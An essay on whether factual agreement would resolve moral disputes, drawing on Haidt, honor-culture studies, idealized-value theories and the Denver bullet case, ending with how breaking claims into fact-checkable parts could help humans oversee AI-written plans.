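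Haidt called this state moral dumbfounding. He argued that people usually reach a moral judgment by quick intuition and reason afterwards to defend it to others. If he is right, the risk of birth defects did not lead these people to condemn incest, and correcting their beliefs about that risk would do little to change their judgment.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman replied in 2015 that participants didn't believe the facts they were told to assume. Someone who doubts that siblings could have sex without harming each other still has her original reason for objecting, even though the interviewer thinks he has removed it. She is in the same position as Adler, the drug official who read a 5 percent risk as 25 percent.

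This is a serious objection, but her disbelief could come from her moral view. In Liu and Ditto's research, people who thought it wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley also thought the plan was less likely to work and expected the man to suffer more. A researcher could check by asking her how reliable the same contraception would be for an unrelated couple. If she trusts it for them but not for the siblings, her judgment of incest is probably influencing her estimate of the risk.

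May describes another objection to Haidt, that people can follow rules they can't state. A native speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to explain why, and nobody concludes that her judgment is groundless. The people who condemned the siblings may have been applying a rule against sex between close relatives. Their reason would then be a value premise rather than a claim about birth defects. So this objection defends their judgment without showing that the facts they cited supported it.

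Reasoning can sometimes change quick judgments. May cites evidence that people can use conscious moral reasoning to correct automatic responses, including implicit racial bias.

### How to tell whether a fact matters to someone

If deterrence is one of several reasons Ellis supports executions, no longer believing that they deter crime should weaken her support but need not end it. Asking her how strongly she supports executions is therefore better than asking which side she is on.

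We can test whether deterrence is Ellis's real reason for supporting execution by looking at cases where it gives less support for execution. If it is her reason, she should see less point in executing a murderer who had expected to die during his crime, since the threat of execution could hardly have stopped him. She should also prefer a long prison sentence if it turns out to deter murder better. If she supports execution just as strongly in both cases, she probably has some other reason.

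A researcher could also ask Ellis to judge a study's method before she sees its result. The students in the 1979 experiment knew which side each study favored when they rated its quality. If Ellis has already called a method sound, she will find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result. Her support should then fall if deterrence was one of her reasons.

Her next arguments are also evidence of her real reasons. She might accept that executions don't deter, then immediately argue that they save money, which she had never mentioned before. If she learns that they cost more than prison and then says that they comfort the victim's family, and her support is as strong as ever, deterrence and cost were probably not her reasons. But if she had said from the start that murderers deserve death and that deterrence only made her more certain, her continued support fits what she told the researcher.

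## Would full information bring moral agreement?

Suppose Ellis and an opponent of the death penalty both learned every relevant fact about it, had nothing to gain from either answer, and spent years thinking it over. According to the convergence conjecture, the two sides in most disputes like theirs would then agree. Nobody can create these conditions, so philosophers have looked for actual disagreements that seem likely to persist under them.

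The conjecture matters most to moral realists who think that people can discover moral truths by careful inquiry. If they are right, Fitzpatrick explains, such inquiry should gradually lead people to agree, as it generally does in science. John Mackie and other critics reply that moral disagreement is too widespread and persistent for that. A realist who accepts the conjecture therefore has to explain what has kept people from agreeing.

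### What might be keeping people apart

In 1988, Richard Boyd attributed moral disagreement mostly to disagreement about facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he expected that "agreement on nonmoral issues would eliminate almost all disagreement" about ordinary moral questions. David Brink added prejudice, lack of imagination and too little systematic reflection as causes.

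Self-interest may also explain some moral disagreement. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, gives the example of Peter Singer and Peter Unger, who argue that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. Anyone who accepted this would have to give up nearly everything she owned or think of herself as a moral monster. So even if Singer and Unger are right, it is unsurprising that almost everyone disagrees with them. Enoch thinks self-interest also helps to explain why people disagree more about ethics than about mathematics, where they usually have less at stake. But it can't explain every case, since the spectators who divided money between two strangers disagreed even though they had nothing to gain.

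Michael Smith argued that moral argument has tended to produce agreement in the past, so we can expect it to resolve disputes that look hopeless now. However, people can also come to agree because of pressure. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), from the research group Forethought, gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that modern values shaped our own, so it is not surprising that history seems to us to have moved in the right direction.

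According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Derek Parfit concluded that it is not irrational to hope for the kind of agreement in ethics that scientists reach. In his view, religion had long constrained moral inquiry, much as it constrained science before the scientific revolution, and people had pursued secular ethics for only a short time. This is a good reason not to treat past failure to agree as final, but it is not evidence that agreement is coming, because a young subject can also split into more schools as it grows.

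### The culture of honor

The best-known test case comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who argued in 1996 that white Southerners in the United States have a "culture of honor." In such a culture, an insult implies that a man is weak enough to bully, so he must make the offender take it back or punish him, with violence if necessary. Nisbett and Cohen traced this attitude to herders from remote parts of Britain who settled in the South. Thieves can easily drive off a herd, and where the law is weak, a reputation for violence may be the owner's best protection.

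In surveys, white Southerners were more likely than Northerners to say that violence was "extremely justified" in response to various affronts, and that a man who didn't respond violently was "not much of a man." Crime figures show that white men in the South were also much more often involved in killings that came from arguments than white men elsewhere, but not in killings during robberies and other serious crimes.

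For another study, Nisbett and Cohen wrote to hundreds of employers around the country, posing as a hardworking 27-year-old from Michigan looking for a job. In one version of the letter, the applicant admitted to a manslaughter conviction. A man in a bar had told onlookers that he was sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, then laughed at the applicant and challenged him to step outside. The man died in the fight. In the other version, the applicant had stolen a vehicle when his family needed money.

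In the 112 replies the researchers analyzed, Southern employers were significantly more sympathetic and helpful to the killer than Northern employers were, but both groups treated the thief alike. So the Southerners weren't simply kinder to people with criminal records. One Southern employer told the killer that anyone could have been in his situation and invited him to stop by, and no Northern reply was as warm. Most employers may not have answered, though, and the replies can't show what the others thought.

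Nisbett and Cohen also arranged for a man to bump into white male students at the University of Michigan and swear at them. Among Southerners, the stress hormone cortisol rose by about 85 percent after the insult, compared with about 40 percent without one. Among Northerners, it rose by about 35 percent with the insult and 40 percent without. This is evidence that insults upset Southerners more, but a man can be furious and still think it wrong to hit someone.

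### Do Northerners and Southerners disagree about the facts?

In 2008 the philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias used these findings against the convergence conjecture. They saw no difference in factual beliefs that would explain the contrast. Both groups would presumably agree that the man in the bar had insulted the applicant, and their religious and cosmological beliefs didn't seem to differ in any relevant way. Self-interest was also unlikely to explain it, since a Southern employer gained nothing by sympathizing with a stranger from Michigan. And there was no sign that Southerners reasoned worse than Northerners.

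The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral psychology, coauthored by Doris, considers whether Southerners would change their minds if they were vividly aware that their code of honor leads to violence. Some might, but others might answer that honor is worth the violence. The entry puts the burden of proof on the realist who expects them to change.

But Doris and Plakias had no measurements showing that the two groups shared the relevant beliefs. They only found it hard to think of a difference, and at least two are plausible. A Southerner may believe that a man who lets an insult pass will soon suffer worse, as Nisbett and Cohen themselves theorize was once true of herders. He and a Northerner would then disagree partly about what happens to men who back down. Each might even be right about his own region, and then they would be like the forager and the city mother, who faced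 different circumstances. The employers may also have made different predictions about the applicant. One who thinks that only an extreme insult could make him violent will worry less about hiring him than one who thinks he has a violent temper. Researchers could ask employers about both beliefs.

Later criticism has made the first explanation less likely. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures? (2014)* raises four objections to the theory that honor works as a deterrent, and proposes instead that honor's rules govern competitions for prestige. If so, a man may fight over an insult without believing that backing down would invite theft, which makes the difference in values look deeper. The article disputes Nisbett and Cohen's explanation of the code, but not the surveys or the letter study. It still recommends pluralism to realists, because honor's principles seem plausible in some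 contexts.

Stephen Stich, who had worked with Doris on the case against the conjecture, has since become more cautious about experiments on moral judgment in general. In *Relativism & Experimental Philosophy*, Stich, Rose and Machery conclude that this research has not yet made a convincing case that different groups hold different moral principles. Few of the studies they review checked whether different non-moral beliefs could explain the results. People with the same principles can also differ in how they think about intentions. In one experiment they cite, researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain region involved in thinking about other people's minds, and participants then based their judgments more on outcomes, presumably without having acquired new moral principles.

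So Nisbett and Cohen give good evidence that attitudes to insults differed between the regions in the 1990s, but much weaker evidence that the difference would remain if everyone agreed on the facts.

### Readiness to forgive

Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, questioned whether Northerners and Southerners disagreed about right and wrong. Both groups might think it wrong to kill a man over an insult, but Southerners might find it easier to forgive. The letter study fits this reading, because an employer who writes that anyone could have been in the applicant's situation is offering an excuse, which the applicant would hardly need if he had done nothing wrong.

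The surveys fit it less well. Someone who calls violence "extremely justified" approves of it rather than forgives it, and someone who thinks less of a man for refusing to fight is condemning restraint. Northerners might also have thought the violence justified, but less strongly. That difference in degree could still be a difference in values.

Fraser and Hauser thought that the Maya farmers who judged letting someone die to be as bad as killing him were a better example of fundamental disagreement. That example has become less secure too, because Stich and colleagues mention a very large unpublished study that found little evidence that cultures vary in how much the distinction between killing and letting die matters to people.

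### Too little reflection

Fitzpatrick replied differently to Doris and Plakias, drawing partly on Stich's own work. Stich and Chandra Sripada had developed a theory of how people acquire their community's norms, which fits the view that most moral judgments are quick, automatic reactions. Many realists, however, think that moral inquiry requires reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Nisbett and Cohen recorded the attitudes people already had, without first asking them to go through such a process.

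A Southerner who reflected in this way might notice that he tells his own children to ignore insults. A Northerner might notice that she admires people who risked their lives for their country's honor. Each would then have a reason to reconsider, and their views might move closer together. But the Southerner could decide that children and men should follow different rules. Fitzpatrick gives a good reason to doubt that the honor case refutes the conjecture, but he doesn't show that reflection would end the disagreement.

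### Realists who don't need agreement

Enoch is a realist, yet he thinks it "overwhelmingly unlikely" that moral disagreement would disappear if everyone got the facts right. In a deliberate caricature, he says nobody expects a Nazi to join the human rights community after a lesson on the physiology of pain and the psychology of humiliation. He advises realists not to rely on factual mistakes alone, since they can also explain disagreement by self-interest, poor reasoning and a failure to imagine other people's lives.

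Enoch also points out that realism is a claim about which moral truths exist, not about how good people are at finding them. A realist could therefore accept that people would disagree forever. But if moral beliefs had no connection with the moral truth, realists would have no reason to trust their own, so he treats this answer as a last resort.

Other realists, such as Russ Shafer-Landau, reject the need for agreement more readily. They argue that scientific disagreements are more common and persistent than critics of realism admit, yet nobody concludes from them that there are no scientific truths. *An Alternative to Relativism* defends a related view called divergentism, which allows for deep moral disagreement without making moral truth relative. If any of these philosophers is right, there could be moral truths even if the conjecture is false. But this would not help two people who had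 hoped to settle their dispute by checking the facts.

### Philosophers who share the facts

In *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Leiter drew on Nietzsche to discuss a different kind of disagreement, the one among moral philosophers. They have argued for more than two thousand years, under what seem to be excellent conditions, without agreeing on any foundational claim about morality. Leiter concluded that there is probably no objective moral truth.

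Their disagreement bears on the convergence conjecture even if that conclusion is wrong. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being they produce, and a follower of Kant, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever they produce, can both know the relevant psychology and economics, agree about every effect of a lie, and still disagree about whether to tell it.

Ralph Wedgwood objected that philosophers do agree on more concrete matters, for example that we should normally keep our promises and not torture people. In a reply to critics, Leiter (2010) answered that the word "normally" hides the real disagreements. He wrote that Mussolini and Roosevelt did not share a morality just because both thought the trains should normally run on time. But the agreement is more useful than this comparison suggests, because people who agree that torture is normally wrong will agree about most actual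 cases of torture, whatever they think about the exceptions.

Philosophers may also be further from ideal conditions than Leiter supposed. In experiments described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that professional philosophers judged familiar moral cases differently depending on the order in which they read them. This is a clear failure of rationality, but it is hard to see how it could explain why a philosopher defends a theory such as Kant's for decades. Wedgwood suggested that many philosophers may not be fully convinced of the theories they defend, but Leiter saw no evidence of this in their writings.

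Another critic, Thomas Carson, pointed out that philosophers also disagree about whether there are moral truths. Leiter's reasoning might then imply that there is no truth about that question either, and Leiter admitted that this problem "looms over the argument." Carson's objection is serious for Leiter's skepticism about moral truth, but it doesn't show that philosophers would agree if they had more facts.

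### What counts as ideal?

Fitzpatrick notes that the ideal conditions are hard to specify. If a person has to know everything and reason perfectly, no human being will ever qualify, and nobody can check whether such people would agree. If a person only has to be well informed and careful, many people already qualify, and they plainly disagree.

A defender of the conjecture could choose a standard in between, such as knowing the important facts and having thought about them long enough. But then he has to say how long is enough. If he answers that anyone who still disagrees has not thought enough, he has made the conjecture true by definition. He does the same if he calls the Southerners irrational because they care about honor. To avoid this, he would need evidence of faulty reasoning that does not depend on which side they take.

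It is also unclear what it means for two people to have the same information. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most preferred a program that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. The first would leave 400 people dead, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Most of this group chose the gamble. An ideal judge would presumably read both descriptions and notice that they are equivalent, but the numbers alone wouldn't settle which program she should choose.

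### Many ideal versions of one person

Some philosophers use ideal conditions to define what is valuable, not only to predict agreement. On their view, something is valuable for a person if she would value it after a suitable process of learning and reflection. Richard Brandt's theory of qualified attitudes, which he applied to the Hopi, was similar. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that this process may have no single result, even for one person.

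Simple factual mistakes cause little trouble. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is a robot that feels nothing. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo in that way. The ideal Alfred only tells the actual one how to pursue something he already wants, the happiness of a real animal.

Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If full information includes having read the novel, her ideal self is an egoist. She might call the book brainwashing before reading it and an awakening afterwards, and no further fact about the world settles which description is right.

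The order in which she learns things could also matter. Suppose she reads a moving memoir by a murder victim's mother and an essay on how grief distorts judgment. She may discount the memoir if she reads the essay first, or find the essay heartless if she reads the memoir first. She has the same information either way but may reach different views of the death penalty.

One could try to avoid this by choosing the right process for her. Carlsmith considers three ways of doing so:

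- Choose a process without asking what she thinks of it. But someone then has to justify, for example, why she should reflect calmly and not passionately, and that is already a judgment about values.
- Use the process she favors now. But she may be torn between several, or favor one that would lock in her mistakes.
- Use the process she would favor after idealization. But this is circular, like choosing the best voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system.

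Full information might also require a mind quite unlike a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, who urges him to fill the world with something he can't understand instead of happy puppies. He can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or has stopped caring about what Carlsmith cares about. He concludes that people have to decide for themselves how far to trust their hypothetical selves.

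Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, likewise argues that idealization produces too many ideal selves to give anyone definite advice. Carlsmith allows that most of these selves might agree on a lot; few, for example, would want to spend their lives eating bricks. Still, if Ellis could end up on either side of the death penalty debate depending on what she read first, full information can't guarantee that she and her opponent would agree.

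### Reflection with better advisers

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what would happen if people had superintelligent AI to help them reflect. They accept that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts, and expect such systems to remove many factual mistakes and obvious errors of reasoning. They still don't expect most people to arrive at the same view.

People now agree about goods such as health, wealth and freedom partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that people should get what they want will both pay for hospitals. But with enough wealth and technology, the first might try to create beings in constant, uniform bliss with hardly any wants, and the second might see little value in that.

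Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare reflection to a walk. People who start from the same place and each walk ten meters in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same destination, which a realist who accepts the convergence conjecture would deny.

But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that moral realism would solve the problem, because the correct moral view might seem so strange that people would not want to act on it. Someone choosing a birthday present for his partner might suspect that after many years of reflection he would give the money to strangers instead, but he might still buy the present. People might also choose AI advisers who share their worldview, as politicians do with human advisers. If there are no objective moral truths, Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason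 why people with different starting points should settle on exactly the same values.

They set a much higher standard than the convergence conjecture. They ask whether most people with power would find the correct view of what makes the future good, in enough detail to produce something close to the best possible future, and then act on it. People could fall far short of this and still agree that slavery and torture are wrong. But the two people who paid for hospitals are a problem even for the weaker conjecture, because they could know all the same facts about bliss and still disagree about whether to create it.

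## Can a value question be broken into parts that can be fact-checked?

People can sometimes settle a practical dispute without agreeing on their values. In 1974 the Denver Police Department wanted to replace its round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, and many people objected. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman helped end the dispute by separating its factual questions from its value questions, and described the case in *Science* in 1976. Dawes (1979) retells the case in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

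### The Denver bullets

The Denver police said round-nosed bullets lacked "stopping effectiveness," the ability to incapacitate someone so that he can't shoot back. A hollow-point bullet flattens on impact, and its supporters said it would stop people better, penetrate less and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others called it an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet that caused far worse injuries. The proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) would have banned it. The city held public hearings, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

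Hammond and Adelman noticed that everyone was arguing for or against particular bullets without separating what a police bullet should accomplish, a question of policy, from what each bullet does, a question of ballistics. As a result, both policymakers and ballistics experts were making poor judgments outside their own expertise.

The two psychologists therefore divided the work. They found out from the policymakers which effects of a bullet mattered, and there were three: the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire, the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each effect. A weighted sum combines the two kinds of judgment:

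*score* = *w*₁*S* + *w*₂*I* + *w*₃*B*

Here *S* is a bullet's rating for stopping effectiveness, *I* its rating for avoiding serious injury, and *B* its rating for sparing bystanders. The experts supply these ratings, and the policymakers supply the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, which express how much each effect matters. The weights are meaningful only if the ratings are on comparable scales.

The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested making them equal. Invented ratings out of 100 show how the sum works, with each weight set at one-third:

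| Bullet | Stopping | Avoiding injury | Sparing bystanders | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-nosed | 30 | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| Hollow-point | 75 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Third bullet | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The real ratings also led to another bullet. Compared with the round-nosed bullet, it stopped people better, was less likely to injure them seriously and was less of a threat to bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the police chief had recommended. The City Council and all the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

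### Why both sides could accept the result

The new bullet was better than the old one on all three effects, so anyone who gave weight to any of them had a reason to prefer it. It had more of the stopping effectiveness the police wanted, and it caused fewer injuries, which was their critics' concern.

This was possible because stopping effectiveness depended largely on the width of the entry wound, while the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders, which were almost perfectly correlated, depended largely on how deeply a bullet penetrates. A more effective bullet therefore didn't have to be more harmful, and anyone who had opposed better stopping power only because they assumed it had to cause more harm had made a factual mistake.

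The weights mattered more in the choice between the new bullet and the hollow-point. In the invented example, someone who put more than two-thirds of the total weight on stopping would choose the hollow-point. Even equal weights favored avoiding harm. The two kinds of harm rose and fell together, so giving each a third of the weight made avoiding harm count about twice as much as stopping an attacker.

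Dawes thought that exact weights usually matter little, and had good evidence for this in prediction tasks. In one study, students tried to predict the grades of 90 graduate students from ten facts about each. Their predictions correlated with the real grades at 0.33 on average. Adding up the ten facts with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60, and the best possible weights gave only 0.69.

But that result depends on the variables not being negatively correlated. Suppose one person ranks bullets by *X* + 2*Y* and another by 2*X* + *Y*. If *X* and *Y* are unrelated, their scores have a correlation of 0.80. If *Y* falls by one point whenever *X* rises by one, the first score is −*X* and the second is *X*, so they rank the bullets in opposite orders.

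Dawes notes that only eight of the Denver bullets were on the "Pareto frontier," meaning that no other bullet was at least as good on both stopping and harm and better on one of them. Any sensible weights would select one of these eight. Among the eight, though, a bullet that stopped people better always did more harm, so the choice depended on the weights. Researchers can use real grades to find which weights predict grades best, but they can't measure how many injuries a safer police officer is worth.

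Some objections don't fit into a weighted sum. A person who thinks the police should never use an outlawed type of bullet will reject it however well it scores on other effects. Choosing which effects to list is also a value judgment. The National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice's *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, a federal summary report from 1975, describes comparisons of how well cartridges incapacitate people, how well they penetrate common materials and how much they endanger bystanders. Those three effects don't include serious injury to the person shot, which mattered so much in Denver.

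### Is the flood plan fair?

An overseer who has to approve an AI system's work could break her judgment into parts in the same way. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgment is reliable. The agenda assumes that an AI system's output has a true quality that someone could in theory know. That assumption is safe when the question is a bullet's stopping power, but more doubtful when the question is whether a budget is fair.

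Suppose an AI system writes a plan for dividing a city's $10 million flood budget between two districts. Harborside has expensive houses, while Millbrook has cheaper houses but more of them. The plan spends $7 million on a sea wall for Harborside and $3 million on pumps for Millbrook, and the system argues that this is fair because it prevents the most damage. The overseer could divide the argument into these subclaims:

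| Subclaim | Kind | What a checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Harborside gets $7 million and Millbrook $3 million | Recorded fact | Add up the budget |
| Millbrook has 60 percent of the homes in the flood zone | Recorded fact | Count them |
| Over 30 years, the plan will prevent $90 million of damage and keep 400 homes from flooding | Forecast | Test the flood model on past storms |
| Swapping the two amounts would prevent $60 million of damage and keep 700 homes from flooding | Forecast | Test the flood model on past storms |
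| "Damage" means the cost of repairing buildings | Definition | See whether the system uses it consistently |
| The fairest plan is the one that prevents the most damage | Value premise | Show what follows from it |

Forecasts are about non-moral facts, but nobody can look up the answer yet. A definition can also hide a value judgment. For example, measuring flood damage only by the cost of repairs leaves out lost wages and ruined furniture, and makes a flood in Harborside look worse because houses there cost more to repair. A fact-checker can find out how much the result changes under another definition, but not which losses ought to count.

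Now suppose the overseer rejects the value premise. She cares about damage, but she also thinks a flood is terrible for a family whatever their house is worth. Let *h* be the value, in millions of dollars, that she puts on sparing one household a flood, beyond the avoided cost of repairs. The AI system's plan is worth 90 + 400*h* to her, and the swapped plan is worth 60 + 700*h*. The two are equal when *h* is 0.1, or $100,000 per household. To choose between them, she only needs to judge whether her figure is above or below $100,000.

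If a fact-checker then finds that the AI system's plan would prevent only $75 million of damage, the dividing line falls to $50,000. Here is how that correction affects three overseers with different values:

| Value of sparing a household | Verdict before the correction | Verdict after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Approve | Approve |
| $80,000 | Approve | Reject |
| $150,000 | Reject | Reject |

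Only the overseer whose figure was $80,000 had made an apparent value error, because her approval depended on the false forecast. The other two still disagree because they hold different value premises, and fact-checking cannot remove that difference.

Another overseer might think that each district should get money in proportion to its homes in the flood zone. She would reject the plan regardless of the forecasts, because Millbrook has 60 percent of those homes but gets 30 percent of the money. Here, as in Stevenson's wage dispute, people's attitudes determine which facts are relevant. An overseer therefore can't tell which subclaims are worth checking until she has settled on a value premise.

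### Splitting claims automatically

An AI system could write thousands of such plans, too many for people to divide by hand. Researchers have built programs that do part of this work, mostly to find factual errors in the output of language models. An early program, FActScore (2023), had a language model break a text into short statements, each containing one piece of information, and measured the share of statements that a source such as Wikipedia supported. SAFE (2024) checked the statements with web searches instead.

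*CREDENCE* (2026) gives a simple example of splitting a sentence into separate claims. If a news report says in one sentence that a prime minister has announced a $50 billion stimulus and that unemployment is down to 3.8 percent, it makes two claims, and one could be true while the other is false. In a procedure described in *DecMetrics* (2025), a model splits a claim and keeps splitting the pieces until none can be divided further. How finely to split a claim is partly a matter of taste. The instructions for *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) told annotators not to split the date of the Capitol riots into one claim about the day and another about the year.

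*VERISCORE* (2024) points out that FActScore and SAFE treated every statement as verifiable. Its method leaves out advice, fiction and subjective opinions. Claimify, introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), uses a language model to check whether each sentence contains anything verifiable. If a sentence mixes verifiable and unverifiable content, the model rewrites it with only the verifiable part.

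*TriQua* (2026) gives the model explicit rules for separating fact from evaluation. The model should leave out value judgments and predictions, so "The innovative Company X released Product Y" becomes "Company X released Product Y." If a text reports someone's opinion, the model should keep only the fact that the person holds it.

These rules make sense for a program that counts factual errors, but they would remove the most important parts of the flood plan, which are the value premise and both forecasts. The overseer would be left with only an accurate report on who gets how much money. A program used for oversight should instead label the value premises and forecasts and show them to her.

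The splitting itself is fairly reliable. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, reports faulty splits in 11 of 120 passages, or 9 percent. In five of the 11, the split slightly changed the meaning. Correcting the faulty splits changed the scores by an average of only 0.006 over all 120 passages. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 extracted claims. One misstated the original text, and another 13 couldn't be understood without the surrounding text.

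Both teams tested their own systems on texts that mostly state facts. A political argument may be harder to divide, because its meaning often depends on how the parts fit together. *DecMetrics* also reports that claims with more parts tended to fail its completeness and correctness tests more often. *CREDENCE* reports that a language model trying to repair a bad split may create new compound claims while breaking up old ones.

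### Does splitting lead to better verdicts?

Splitting a question well helps only if someone can check the parts and combine the results. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested this by dividing 399 complex rumors, posted on Twitter during breaking news, into 1,169 subclaims. Annotators judged each subclaim and marked the sentences in news articles that supported their judgment. The researchers then asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, whether each original rumor was true or false, and gave it different kinds of help.

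They measured its performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that here gives equal importance to true and false rumors:

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumor and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Subclaims with correct verdicts, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Subclaims with correct verdicts, and the matching evidence for each | 0.627 |
| Subclaims with the model's own verdicts, and the matching evidence for each | 0.596 |
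| Subclaims with the model's own verdicts, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

Splitting helped most when people had judged each part and found the evidence for it. In the last row, which is closest to a fully automatic system, splitting made the results much worse. The model's wrong verdicts on the subclaims seem to have caused this, because the model scored 0.581 with the same repeated evidence and no verdicts.

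Even with a correct verdict on every part, the model scored only 0.627. Some parts were labeled "unverified," so it had to guess, but it also seems to have been poor at working out what the parts implied about the whole. A stronger model would probably do better, but it may also benefit less from splitting. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims made almost no difference to the accuracy of GPT-4, one of the best models at the time, and multiplied the cost by two to four.

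Some recent methods try to keep the parts connected to the whole. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) notes that aggressive splitting can strip away context, so its method rescores each piece of evidence by how well it supports the full claim. Too little splitting is also a problem. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the model often treated a claim with several parts as one unit and accepted it when the evidence supported only some of its parts.

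### Many subclaims with the same mistake

*MiniCheck* counted a claim as supported only if every part of it was supported. Under this rule, small errors add up. If a checker has an independent 3 percent chance of wrongly rejecting each of a plan's 20 true subclaims, it will accept the whole plan only 54 percent of the time.

The errors often won't be independent. Suppose three AI checkers each approve the flood forecasts, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same flood map and are wrong exactly when the map is, the chance is still one in ten. Checkers built from the same language model can share mistakes even if they use different maps. An overseer who sees three approvals may not realize that she has only one piece of evidence.

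But a shared mistake doesn't always change which plan an overseer prefers. If floods will be half as frequent in both districts as the map implies, the AI system's plan is worth 45 + 200*h* and the swapped plan 30 + 350*h*. They are still equal at $100,000 per household, so no overseer's preference changes, although both plans may now cost more than they save. If the map is wrong only about Harborside, the plans are equal at a different value per household. So an overseer comparing plans should look first for mistakes that affect one plan more than the other.

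Akhter and colleagues left it to future work to compare different rules for combining subclaims. The best rule may depend on the question, because a list of facts is false if any item is false, but a plan can be fair even if the system got one minor forecast wrong.

### Words that describe and judge at once

Some words make it hard to sort subclaims into facts and values. The philosopher Bernard Williams called ideas such as treachery, brutality and courage "thick" ethical concepts. Calling a man brutal describes what he does and condemns him for it. Similarly, calling a levee safe means that it probably won't fail and that people ought to accept the remaining risk.

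Hilary Putnam argued that "cruel" can't be divided into a neutral description, such as "causes severe pain," and an expression of disapproval. In his example, deliberately corrupting a talented young person to keep him from fulfilling his talent may be extremely cruel even if he never feels any obvious pain. The neutral description would also include a dentist who has run out of anesthetic. Putnam thought that a person who didn't understand the moral concern behind the word could not predict which new cases it would cover. If so, no list of neutral facts has the same meaning as "cruel," and a fact-checker who replaces the word with such a list is checking a different claim.

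A checker can judge one prison guard without a definition of cruelty that covers every case. She can find out what he did, what he knew, how much the prisoner suffered and whether the guard had any other way to keep order. People who agree about all this can still disagree about whether he was cruel, but not because one of them has the facts wrong. Hammond and Adelman similarly asked experts about three probabilities instead of asking which bullet was humane.

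This reply works for judging a single case, but Putnam's point still matters when someone chooses which facts to check. A person who didn't understand why people object to cruelty might ask how much pain the guard caused but not whether he enjoyed it. An overseer who uses a program to split claims should therefore look for questions it left out, because fact-checking the parts it lists won't reveal them.

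Deleting an evaluative word can also remove a factual claim. *TriQua*'s rule for "innovative" seems to require a program to reduce "The guard brutally restrained the prisoner" to "The guard restrained the prisoner." A fact-checker would then find the sentence true without checking the more important claim implied by "brutally," that the guard used far more force than he needed.

### How much evidence is enough?

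A fact-check usually ends with a verdict such as "true" or "false," but evidence rarely makes a claim certain. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists therefore make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis. They have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Wavell likewise holds in *The Rationality of Values* that scientists accept and reject hypotheses based on evaluations.

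Suppose the flood plan assumes that an old levee will hold. If the city trusts the levee and it fails, the damage will be $200 million. If the city doesn't trust it and it would have held, the city will waste $5 million on repairs. Let *p* be the probability that the levee will hold. Trusting it has the lower expected cost only if

(1 − *p*) × 200 < *p* × 5

which means that *p* has to be above about 97.6 percent. A checker who is 95 percent sure that the levee will hold might mark the claim "true," but for this decision her evidence isn't good enough. If a failure would cost only $5 million, anything above 50 percent would do.

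The threshold for calling a subclaim "unverified" also affects how useful a checker is. Akhter and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B, which gave that label to 16 percent of subclaims, with another program that gave it to 35 percent. Qwen caught 31 percent of the false subclaims and the other program caught 4 percent, but most of the subclaims Qwen called false were not false. Whether an overseer should prefer Qwen depends on how much worse it is to miss a false claim than to reject a sound one.

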